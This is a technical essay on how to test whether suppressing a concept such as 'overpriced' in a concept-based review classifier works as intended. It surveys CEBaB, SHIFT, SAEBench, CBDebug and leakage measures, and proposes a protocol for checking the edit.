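With invented values of s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the correction raises the observed 79 per cent to 87 per cent and lowers the assumed base rate from 26 per cent to 20, so the lift rises from 3.0 to 4.2. Errors that are equally common in both groups therefore make an edit look less precise than it was. If the model makes more false alarms among flipped reviews, as with the wobbly chairs, the edit can look more precise than it was, so the user needs separate estimates of s and f for the two groups.

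### Controls

Lift can be high even when the detector for "overpriced" does nothing useful. Reviews with small margins are often mixed, as when a customer loved the meal but resented the bill. If mixed reviews mention price more often than purely negative ones, almost any edit that favours "positive" will flip many reviews with complaints about price.

The easiest control to run is the constant from the start of this section. This means ranking the negative predictions by margin and running the same entailment check on the 2,726 with the smallest margins. If 75 per cent of these reviews complain about price, suppressing "overpriced" did little more than flip borderline predictions. A rate of 35 per cent would mean that closeness to the boundary cannot explain why the edit flipped so many price complaints.

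Suppressing unrelated concepts as controls tests whether the name "overpriced" fits the part of the classifier that the user switched off. A single control may have a small weight and flip almost nothing, so it is better to suppress at least twenty, one at a time, each with an average net contribution close to that of "overpriced". If the texts whose predictions flip when "rude staff" is suppressed mention price as often as those that flip when "overpriced" is suppressed, the two detectors are probably responding to the same general displeasure.

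### Labels given under the user's rule

None of these checks shows that a flipped label is right. The lobster review and the taco review both contain the complaint that Sun and colleagues removed, but only the lobster review can reasonably be labeled positive afterwards. A person who knows the rule has to decide whether a flipped label is right.

The question for her might be, "Leaving aside everything the customer says about prices, is this review positive or negative?" The answer choices should include "nothing left to judge", for reviews like the one about the $32 haircut. She should not see the classifier's prediction, and the sample should mix flipped and unflipped reviews so that she cannot guess it.

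Her answers give two error rates. The first is the share of flipped reviews that she calls negative, which are wrong flips. The second is the share of unflipped reviews with a complaint about price that she calls positive, which are missed flips. A sample of 200 reviews from each group is enough to estimate each rate to within about seven percentage points. Several people should label every review, since they may disagree about what remains once price is gone. These labels also make accuracy a usable measure again, because they record what the edited classifier is supposed to predict.

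### Pairs of texts that differ in one concept

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB on the idea that it is easier to show someone a review without a certain part than to ask her to ignore that part. They started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers rewrote each review to meet a goal for one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), such as making the service good or hiding any opinion of the food, while leaving everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text's view of each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority label for the aspect matched the goal in 99 per cent of the edits.

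Each rewritten text has its own rating, so one can compare how much a complaint changes readers' ratings with how much it changes a classifier's predictions. Abraham and colleagues made this comparison for BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained to predict the star ratings.

| Complaint hidden | Average rise in readers' ratings (stars) | Average rise in BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
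| Food | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Service | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ambiance | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The same pairs could test suppression. In each pair, x is the review with the complaint and x′ is the version without it. N is the original classifier and N₋ is the classifier after suppression. If the complaint no longer has any influence, N₋(x) equals N₋(x′). A gap between them would mean that the classifier still responds to the complaint through "hidden fees" or some other concept. A classifier that labels everything positive would pass this test too, so N₋(x) must also be compared with N(x′). These are equal if suppressing the concept has the same effect as deleting the complaint from the text.

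CEBaB's main measure is close to this second comparison. Abraham and colleagues measure the distance between the change an explanation method predicts for an edit and the change in the classifier's output when the text is rewritten. Most of the six published methods they tested did no better than a simple baseline, which looks up another review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output for that review.

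Two of the six, INLP and CausaLM, remove a concept from the model's internal representation, so they are the methods in the study most similar to suppression. For a BERT classifier with two classes, the average error was 0.19 for the baseline, 0.51 for INLP, 0.57 for CausaLM and 0.60 for random guesses. With RoBERTa, the base model that Sun and colleagues used, the error was 0.18 for the baseline and 0.31 for INLP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods because they can only estimate the effect of hiding an aspect, while the pairs also include edits that change an aspect from bad to good. Still, deleting a concept inside a model evidently does not always have the same effect as deleting it from the text.

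Human rewriting has faults too. One printed CEBaB pair consists of two rewrites of the same review. "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" was meant to criticise the ambiance, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" was meant to hide any opinion of it. Readers gave them one star and five stars respectively. CEBaB treats the two as differing only in ambiance, but the customer's overall verdict differs too. In the 176 cases where two people independently made the same kind of edit to the same review, the resulting ratings mostly differed by no more than one star. CEBaB also has no aspect for price, so testing "overpriced" would require new pairs.

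Later work looked for pairs that take less effort to make. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses CEBaB's rewritten reviews but also tries matching a review with a different customer's review that has the desired aspect labels. This requires labels but no rewriting, though the two customers may differ in ways the labels don't record.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB's reviews are short and simple, that it has only four concepts, and that a rewritten review only approximates what the customer would have written. They specify a causal model of which concepts influence which others, and a language model turns the concept values into a text. To make a pair of texts, they change one concept, update whatever depends on it, and generate the text again with all other inputs fixed. Their three datasets cover medical symptoms, job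 applications and the risk of workplace violence. Methods that match texts by their representations in a fine-tuned model did best overall, but still left considerable room for improvement.

The two designs can differ on what counts as a correct flip. CEBaB's instructions tell the worker to change one aspect and hold the rest constant, so "Probably won't return" would stay in the taco review. In a model like that of Toker and colleagues, where food affects the wish to return, the sentence would change along with the food. A user therefore has to choose between these two definitions before collecting any pairs.

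Toker and colleagues also propose order-faithfulness, which measures whether a method ranks the effects of two concept changes in the right order, even if it gets their sizes wrong. If deleting the complaints about unappetizing food from a review shifts the prediction more than deleting the complaints about price, order-faithfulness would test whether suppressing the concept "unappetizing food" also shifts it more than suppressing "overpriced" does.

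### A benchmark where the right answer is known

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) list CEBaB among ten datasets commonly used for concept bottleneck models, and mark it as having noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts and no clear practical use. They instead generate artificial data from a known rule. One task is to classify pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" by body parts such as antennae, knees and foot shape.

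The benchmark measures interventions rather than suppression, allowing corrections to at most one concept per robot, at most three, or all of them. It reports the change in accuracy and the Gain, which is the accuracy after the corrections minus that of an ordinary network, here 88 per cent. With the concepts from the true rule, correcting everything raised the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent, for a Gain of about four points. With a concept list that lacked some foot shapes, the model reached only 85.7 per cent, because nobody can correct a concept that is not on the list.

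A second task, checking Sudoku boards, measures how much human work the model saves. The model decides only the boards it is confident about, with a target of 99 per cent accuracy, and passes the rest to a person, who may verify individual rows, columns or blocks. WorkSaved is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts the person has to verify. On sharp images, the standard model's WorkSaved averaged 79.8 per cent with no verification and 81.9 per cent with up to three checks per board. It fell to 74.5 per cent with no limit on checks, because the extra checks took more work than they saved.

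The most important result for suppression comes from concepts labelled by a program, which is also how CB-LLM gets its training scores. On these concepts, the standard model became less accurate when users supplied the true values. With one such list, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent after all the corrections. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions with the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent". On the robots that received an intervention, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the rounded answers and by 14.7 points with the true values. With two other machine-made lists, the two drops were identical. Most or all of the damage therefore came from replacing a graded score with a yes or no, which suggests that the grading had carried extra information about the class. A single run on photographs of 25 bird species gave a similar result. Correcting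 every concept raised accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent with human labels but lowered it from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent with automatic ones.

A CB-LLM user could apply this control by replacing each activation of "overpriced" with one of two typical values, one for reviews where the detector finds the concept and one for the rest, and then counting the flipped predictions. The replacement doesn't change whether the concept is detected in any review, so these flips come from differences in activation within each group, which the concept's name may not explain.

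The benchmark also shows that an automatic checker's average accuracy can be misleading. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80 per cent of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11 per cent. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An entailment model with good average accuracy could be just as weak on "overpriced".

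In an experiment that comes close to suppression, Skirzyński and colleagues prevented a model from giving "has knees" a negative weight. The true weight is negative, and training set the model's weight to zero. Correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model. They measured accuracy against labels that depend on knees, so a user who wanted knees ignored would not consider the smaller gain a defect.

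Even though the rule is known, the labels she wants depend on whether "ignore knees" means treating every robot as if it had no knees or as if it had an average amount. The rule adds 6 points for each of five features and 8 for pointy feet, subtracts 3 for knees and 2 for elbows, and then subtracts 16.5 from the total. A positive score favours "Glorp". A robot with three of the five features, flat feet, knees and no elbows scores 18 − 3 − 16.5 = −1.5, so it is very probably a Drent. If every robot is treated as having no knees, this one scores +1.5 and becomes a Glorp. But the 16.5 was chosen to make the two classes equally common with knees included. Treating every robot as having an average amount restores that balance by raising the 16.5 to 18, which gives this robot a score of exactly 0.

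### A protocol for checking an edit

These steps would suit a user who wants to suppress one concept in a review classifier. As a rough guide to cost, Abraham and colleagues paid 25 cents for each rewritten review and 35 cents for labeling ten. Yelp reviews are often longer than theirs.

1. Write down the rule before looking at any flips. For price, it should state whether praise for low prices also stops counting, and what to do with overall verdicts such as "won't return".
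2. Save every prediction and margin before and after the edit, and list the flips by direction.
3. Label about 200 flipped and 200 unflipped reviews for the presence of the concept. Use them to choose the entailment model's wording and threshold, and a fresh sample to measure its errors.
4. Fill in the two-by-two table for all texts that could have flipped. Report the lift and both flip rates, corrected for the errors.
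5. Repeat the check on an equal number of reviews with the smallest margins, and on the flips from at least twenty unrelated concepts. If the results resemble those for the real edit, stop here, because the edit is not specific to the concept.
6. Have several people label 200 flipped reviews and 200 unflipped ones that contain the concept, under the rule from step 1. With five people, this makes 2,000 judgements, or $70 at the CEBaB rate.
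7. Have people delete the complaint from 100 reviews, for about $25, and compare the edited classifier's predictions on both versions. Differences show that the complaint still has influence through other concepts.

The user should also decide in advance how many wrong flips she will accept. More wrong flips are acceptable if a restaurant guide uses the labels to sort reviews for browsing than if a company uses them to decide which restaurants to drop.

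## Experiments in which the unwanted concept is known in advance

A researcher can avoid the problem with Yelp's star ratings by introducing the unwanted concept herself. She picks a label that does not depend on the concept, then selects training texts in which the two coincide, so that a classifier can learn either one. After training, she removes the concept from the classifier and tests it on texts where the two do not coincide. The test labels are still correct when the concept is ignored, so she can use them to check whether each flipped prediction is right or wrong.

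In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender no longer predicted profession.

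### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It had no list of named concepts, so a user could not simply switch off "gender". Marks and colleagues first had to find where the model represented it, and for this they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features:

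x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of numbers at one point inside the model, vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this text, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero on any given text. The last term, ε(x), is the part of x that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. In this study it accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Setting fᵢ to zero removes feature i and leaves everything else in place, including ε(x), which may contain some information about gender.

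The method, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps.

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error on the training texts would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. In a linear final layer, this effect is just the feature's contribution. Pythia's later layers are not linear, so Marks and colleagues approximated it by measuring the slope at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. This left 67 features.
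2. Read each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The reader sees passages from a general text collection in which the feature is strongest, and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero for every text.
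4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased training set with those features still at zero.

The method's main advantage is that it works without biographies of male nurses or female professors. But the readers had introduced the unwanted concept themselves, so the experiment is a weak test of whether someone who did not know the concept was gender would have found it.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
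|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the test set's gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen the same way | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the share of people whose gender one would guess correctly by reading a prediction of "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50 per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. It matters because average accuracy can look acceptable even when the classifier gets most male nurses wrong.

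The first two columns also show how many flips were right. Let a be the accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and c the accuracy on those that conflict with it. In a conflicting biography, the guess about gender is right exactly when the guess about profession is wrong. Since the two halves of the test set are equally large,

profession accuracy = (a + c) ÷ 2

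gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c) ÷ 2

Adding and subtracting these gives a = profession + gender − 0.5 and c = profession − gender + 0.5. The original classifier was right on 99.3 per cent of the biographies that fit the pattern and 24.5 per cent of those that conflict with it. After SHIFT, its accuracy was 92.5 per cent and 84.5 per cent. The edit corrected the predictions for a net 60 of every 100 conflicting biographies and made the predictions wrong for about 7 of every 100 that fit. If few flips cancelled each other out, roughly nine in ten were right. Sun and colleagues could not calculate this share for Yelp.

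Human judgement did as well as labels in choosing which features to remove. When Marks and colleagues picked the 55 features with the greatest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, average accuracy was the same as with the hand-picked features, and worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Removing individual neurons worked badly even when the labels were used to choose them. The neurons were also too hard to interpret for a person to choose them by hand. Crowd workers rated the interpretability of the 30 most influential neurons at 36 out of 100 on average, compared with 81.5 for the 30 most influential features.

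Concept Bottleneck Probing, one of the baselines, is the closest of these methods to a concept-based text classifier. It scores each biography by its similarity to a set of concept vectors and predicts the profession from those scores alone. Its gender accuracy of 60.1 per cent means that some information about gender remained.

A later version of the study repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with more mixed results. Removing 43 of 46 features lowered gender accuracy from 81.9 to 51.5 per cent, so gender had almost no influence left. But profession accuracy rose only from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent, and the worst group reached just 50.0, evidently because the removed features also carried some information about profession. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0 per cent and the worst group to 92.9, while gender accuracy stayed near chance. On this model, Concept Bottleneck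 Probing, at 90.2 per cent, did better than SHIFT without retraining. Removing 43 random features, a kind of control that the Yelp experiment lacked, changed almost nothing.

### Gender may be too easy a concept to remove

English biographies mark gender with a small set of words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the test too simple. Ten of the 55 features Marks and colleagues removed come right after the model's embedding layer, where the model has done little more than look up each word. Removing only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 per cent from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent.

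The post also describes an edit that needs no autoencoder. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts and trained an ordinary linear classifier on what remained. With an early layer of Pythia, this classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, it reached only 86.5 per cent.

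The post concludes only that this dataset cannot show whether SHIFT is a good method. Price complaints are harder to remove than pronouns because they may share no key word. The Las Vegas diner was "shocked by the prices" and the salon customer called the owners "money grubbing", so deleting "expensive" would leave both reviews unchanged. A method that succeeds on gender by finding a dozen words may therefore do much worse on "overpriced".

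Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether removing a bias also removes the model's ability to recognise the group concerned. They switched off features in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model of the same family. This weakened stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. Choosing features by their effect on the output, as SHIFT does, worked best for race and gender, while choosing features whose strength correlated with the attribute worked better for stereotypes about education. Similarly, a user who suppresses "overpriced" wants the classifier to remain able to detect complaints about price but stop using them in its prediction.

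### Automating the test

A person can read 67 features for one classifier, but doing this for hundreds of feature dictionaries isn't feasible. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic test. A language model can judge whether each feature relates to the unwanted concept, or the program can skip that step and finish in seconds. The paper acknowledges that its tests depend on people's ideas about which concepts a model should represent separately, and that the model may separate concepts differently.

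Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the test part of a standard suite under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. The program trains one classifier on biased data and a second to predict the unwanted concept. It sets to zero the k features that matter most to the second classifier, then measures the first one's accuracy on balanced data without retraining it. This requires labels for the unwanted concept, which SHIFT does not. The score compares three accuracies, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out:

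score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of a classifier trained on the right concept − accuracy before)

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines a score that is 1 if removing the spurious concept recovers all the accuracy lost to it, and 0 if it recovers none. By the same formula, Marks and colleagues' hand-picked edit scores 0.86 on Pythia ((88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9)) but only 0.30 on Gemma.

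The formula can give the same low score for two different failures. On Gemma, the edit reduced gender accuracy almost to chance, as intended, but the score was low because profession accuracy fell too. The score would be equally low if the edit had left profession accuracy intact but most of gender's influence in place. Karvonen and colleagues distinguish these failures in principle. They call a concept's features complete if a small set of them captures the whole concept, and isolated if they carry nothing else. If a user of a review classifier switches off "overpriced" and "hidden fees" stays active, that is a failure of completeness. A price detector that also responds to slow service is a failure of isolation. Reporting gender accuracy and profession accuracy separately distinguishes the two failures, which a single accuracy score combines.

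Karvonen and colleagues ran their suite on more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, removing between 5 and 500 features at a time. A design called Matryoshka, which trains several nested dictionaries of different sizes together, did best at separating concepts. It was slightly worse than its rivals at accurately reconstructing the model's internal state from a few features, which is how researchers usually choose dictionaries. So a dictionary that reconstructs this state well is not necessarily good for removing a concept.

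David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, has since audited the suite and advises against using this test at all. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first measured the test's noise on one widely used dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. Scores varied with the random seed, so if two dictionaries are each tested once, their scores must differ by at least 0.03 with ten features removed, or 0.09 with 500, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

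His second check tracked dictionaries' scores during training. A dictionary should improve as it trains, but with 500 features removed, the scores fell during training. With ten removed, they fell for two of the four dictionaries.

The third check used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could measure exactly how well each dictionary had recovered them. With ten features removed, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a perfect dictionary he had built from the true features. With 500 removed, the correlation between a dictionary's score and its true quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. One likely reason is that a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted concept in a single feature, so the other 499 removals can only do damage.

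Targeted Probe Perturbation, a companion test in the suite, did no better. It removes the features that matter most to one class, such as one profession. Its score is the loss of accuracy on that class minus the average loss on the other classes. These scores also fell during training when the test removed 50 or more features, and when it removed ten, they were unrelated to how well a dictionary had recovered the true features.

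These failures don't undermine Marks and colleagues' figures, which directly measure accuracy on balanced biographies. But they do mean that removing a fixed number of features and watching one score is a poor way to tell whether a model stores two concepts separately. Similarly, if a user of a review classifier suppresses 20 price-related concepts and accuracy under her rule improves, she still doesn't know whether suppressing one of them would have been enough or whether suppressing the other 19 did harm.

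### Removal with and without retraining

Retraining improved SHIFT's results on both models, although gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training set. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, by Eric Enouen and Sainyam Galhotra, reports that ordinary retraining worked much less well in concept-based image classifiers. Its main dataset, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land, so a classifier can do well in training by using the background.

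Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways in which removal alone can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones, so the removed concepts still influence predictions. The classifier may also have relied on the removed concepts so heavily that it performs badly without them. To address these problems, they propose a three-step retraining method called CBDebug.

In the first step, labelling, the program records how strongly each training image activates the concepts the user has marked as irrelevant, such as "beach" and "forest", so nobody has to annotate the backgrounds by hand.

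The second step, reweighting, makes the marked concepts useless for predicting the class. The program makes a copy of the training data in which it shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between class and background. It then trains a small model to tell, from an image's class and its marked activations, whether the pair comes from the shuffled copy or the original. If η is the estimated probability that the pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight in retraining is

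u = η ÷ (1 − η)

When the two copies are the same size, this ratio estimates how common the combination would be if class and background were independent, divided by how common it actually is. For example, an invented set of 100 photographs has 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. If class and background were independent, each of the four combinations would make up 25 per cent of the photographs. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5. The 45 waterbirds on water then have a total weight of 25, as do the 5 on land.

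A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so the third step, augmentation, alters some of the common images. The lower an image's weight, the more likely the program is to alter it. For example, it may blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on a lake. The label stays "waterbird" because the user has declared bamboo irrelevant. The program then retrains the classifier on the altered images, using the weights from the second step.

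Enouen and Galhotra tried this on two kinds of classifier, after six people had marked the concepts to remove. The first was the post-hoc design of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, here with 10 to 30 named concepts, and the second was PIP-Net, which uses 100 to 200 typical image patches as its concepts. MetaShift is another set of photographs with a known spurious link. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

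| Classifier and dataset | Original | Removal only | Removal, then ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% |

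Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and made the post-hoc classifier considerably worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the shorter concept list caused this, since a classifier with few concepts may have relied on the background instead of the useful ones. When a language model chose the concepts to remove, the damage was smaller on MetaShift, where the post-hoc classifier's worst-group accuracy fell to 79.6 per cent, but greater on Waterbirds, where it fell to 2.5 per cent. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 19.9 per cent. A drop that large suggests that the edit pushed predictions as a whole towards one class, which can happen when the final layer's bias was fitted before the concepts were removed.

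Ordinary retraining fixed only part of this. On Waterbirds, the most influential concepts included "lake" and "forest" before the edit, and "water" and "bamboo" after removal and ordinary retraining. The background still helped predict the labels of the training photographs, so the classifier used other background concepts. After CBDebug, the most influential concepts were parts of birds, such as a hooked beak or an olive crown.

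This probably explains the difference from SHIFT. Marks and colleagues removed 55 of the 67 influential features, which left little information about gender for retraining to use, whereas the bird classifier could still use "water". Suppressing "overpriced" in a Yelp classifier is closer to the bird case, because "hidden fees" and "excessive fees" stay on the list and still help predict the star ratings.

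CBDebug's gains are highly uncertain. On Waterbirds, the post-hoc classifier's worst-group accuracy of 51.9 per cent has a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. In three of the four rows, most of the improvement over ordinary retraining came from reweighting, and on Waterbirds the post-hoc classifier did slightly better without augmentation. On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

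Reweighting needs some training examples that go against the pattern. If the 100 photographs contained no waterbirds on land, there would be nothing to give extra weight to. For the same reason, reweighting could not have helped with Marks and colleagues' training set, which had no male nurses.

### Estimating the retrained model, and relearning

Retraining a large model after every edit is expensive. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, avoids it for image classifiers by estimating what retraining would have produced. The estimate uses influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model's parameters would change if its training data or objective changed slightly. In the simplest form, with θ for the current parameters and L₋ for the training loss once the concept is gone,

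θ after retraining ≈ θ − H⁻¹ ∇L₋(θ)

The gradient ∇L₋(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the current parameters, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives how quickly the gradient changes. Together they determine a single step towards the new minimum, which replaces a full training run. The approximation is best when the removed concept mattered little, because the new minimum is then close to the old one.

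Even a perfect influence-function estimate would only reproduce the result of retraining on the same data. For the post-hoc classifier on Waterbirds, that would mean a worst-group accuracy of about 33 per cent, with "water" and "bamboo" back among the leading concepts. Influence functions therefore help users who want the result of retraining faster, but, like retraining, they do not solve the problem of training labels that reward the unwanted concept.

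Language models can also recover a removed concept. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most associated with a concept and then retrained the models. Performance returned quickly, and the concept reappeared in other neurons, often ones that had already responded to something similar. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the removed features stayed at zero during retraining and only the classifier on top had to adapt, which left fewer ways for gender to return. If retraining changes the whole network, it may undo the edit, so users would need to repeat their tests afterwards.

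### Planting a price complaint

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug only on images, so its performance on text is unknown. The first two steps need only activations and class labels, so they would apply to text unchanged. For the third, if a user wants the classifier to ignore price, a program could insert a sentence such as "The bill was outrageous" into a glowing review and keep the label "positive".

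Reweighting would be difficult with CB-LLM, however. The label-based correction sets its training scores for "overpriced" to zero on every positive review. If the detector learned this well, few positive reviews would have a high activation for "overpriced", even among those that complain about price. Those few would receive very large weights, and many of them might be errors. Taking the activations from a separate detector that never used the star ratings could avoid this problem.

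An experiment could also plant price complaints in the training data, as Marks and colleagues did with gender. A classifier might learn to tell restaurant reviews from hair-salon reviews using a training set in which every restaurant review complains about price and no salon review does. The test set would contain equal numbers of all four combinations of business type and presence or absence of a price complaint. The correct label would always be clear because the type of business doesn't depend on the customer's opinion of the price. Price complaints also take too many forms to delete with a list of words.

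The same test set could be used to compare different kinds of edit. One could suppress "overpriced" in a concept-based classifier, suppress it and retrain, or show a language model the biased training examples and tell it in its prompt to ignore anything about price. Accuracy on restaurant reviews without a price complaint and salon reviews with one would measure how much influence price still has. Accuracy on the other two groups would measure how much damage the edit does. The experiment would not settle whether the taco-shop review should count as positive once the food is ignored, because planted labels can't determine what a reviewer's opinion would be without one of the reasons for it.

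## Why a removed concept can still shape predictions

Suppressing "overpriced" removes one term from the sum that decides a review's class. But a customer's anger about the bill may also have raised other terms, which the edit doesn't change. Some of these belong to concepts that mean nearly the same thing, and others to concepts with unrelated names, such as "rude staff", whose detectors may have learned to respond to unhappy customers in general.

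### Near-duplicates and opposites

Sun and colleagues list at least five Yelp concept names besides "overpriced" that concern money. "Hidden fees", "excessive fees" and "inaccurate medical bills" count towards "negative", and "great value for the price" and "competitive interest rates" count towards "positive".

When a suppressed concept has a near-duplicate, the influence that remains depends on how training divided the weight between them. Suppose two concepts had identical activations on every review, and the classifier needed a total weight of 6 on the pair. The main part of CB-LLM's penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 6 for any split. The small remaining part is based on the sum of squares, which is lower for an equal split (3² + 3² = 18) than when one concept has all the weight (6² + 0² = 36). Each concept therefore gets a weight of 3, and suppressing one removes half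 the pair's influence.

Real near-duplicates differ slightly, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The squared part makes up only 1 per cent of the penalty, so a slight advantage in predicting star ratings may be enough for one concept to take nearly all the weight. If "hidden fees" took that weight, suppressing "overpriced" would have almost no effect. The 2,726 flips show that "overpriced" had a substantial weight in Sun and colleagues' classifier, but they don't show how much of the price complaints' influence went through other concepts.

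Suppressing a concept can fail to flip a prediction if copies of the concept share its contribution. In the invented Review A, "overpriced" contributed 3.0 and the margin was 1.2, so suppressing it changed the prediction. If the same 3.0 had been split equally between "overpriced" and two copies of it, suppressing "overpriced" would have removed only 1.0, and the review would have stayed negative with a margin of 0.2.

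Suppressing a concept but not its opposite causes a different problem, because price still affects predictions in one direction. For example, customers might complain about the bill at a restaurant in an expensive city and praise it at a similar restaurant in a cheap town. If a complaint adds 3 to the difference between the class scores and praise subtracts 3, price separates the two restaurants' reviews by 6. Suppressing "overpriced" removes only the effect of the complaint, so the restaurant in the cheap town keeps an advantage of 3, even though Sun and colleagues gave differences between locations as a reason for the edit.

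A user can look for the rest of the group by reading the concept names, or by checking which activations rise and fall together across many reviews. She could also compare the names using the sentence-embedding model that scored the training reviews. That model tends to place opposites close together because they share a subject, which caused problems when it labeled reviews but helps a user who wants to find opposites as well. The search can also return concepts the user may want to keep. For example, a complaint about an inaccurate medical bill may concern a clerk's mistake rather than the price.

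Pairs of reviews show which concepts still respond to price, whatever their names. Let x be a review with a price complaint, x′ the same review without it, a(i, x) the activation of concept i on x, and v(i) the concept's net weight towards "negative". With a linear final layer, the influence that the complaint keeps after suppression is exactly

Σ v(i) · [a(i, x) − a(i, x′)], summed over every concept except "overpriced"

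If "hidden fees" accounts for most of this sum, the user can suppress that concept too. If the sum is spread thinly over forty concepts, including "rude staff" and "unattractive store layout", the cause is probably leakage, and suppressing more price concepts will not fix it.

### Leakage and one way to measure it

Leakage means an activation contains information beyond what the concept's name covers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses mutual information to distinguish two kinds of leakage. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, usually measured in bits.

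Inter-concept leakage occurs when the activation for one concept gives more information about a second concept than the true presence of the first would. For example, if expensive restaurants often have rude waiters, a review that complains about price is somewhat more likely to complain about the staff. If the "overpriced" activation predicts complaints about the staff better than a true complaint about price does, it has leaked information about the staff. Task leakage occurs when the activation gives more information about the class label than the true concept does.

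Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn task leakage into a score, called concepts-task leakage (CTL). For concept i, with activation ĉᵢ, true value cᵢ and class label y,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows anything else, which is 1 bit when two classes are equally common. Dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. A second score measures inter-concept leakage with the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts.

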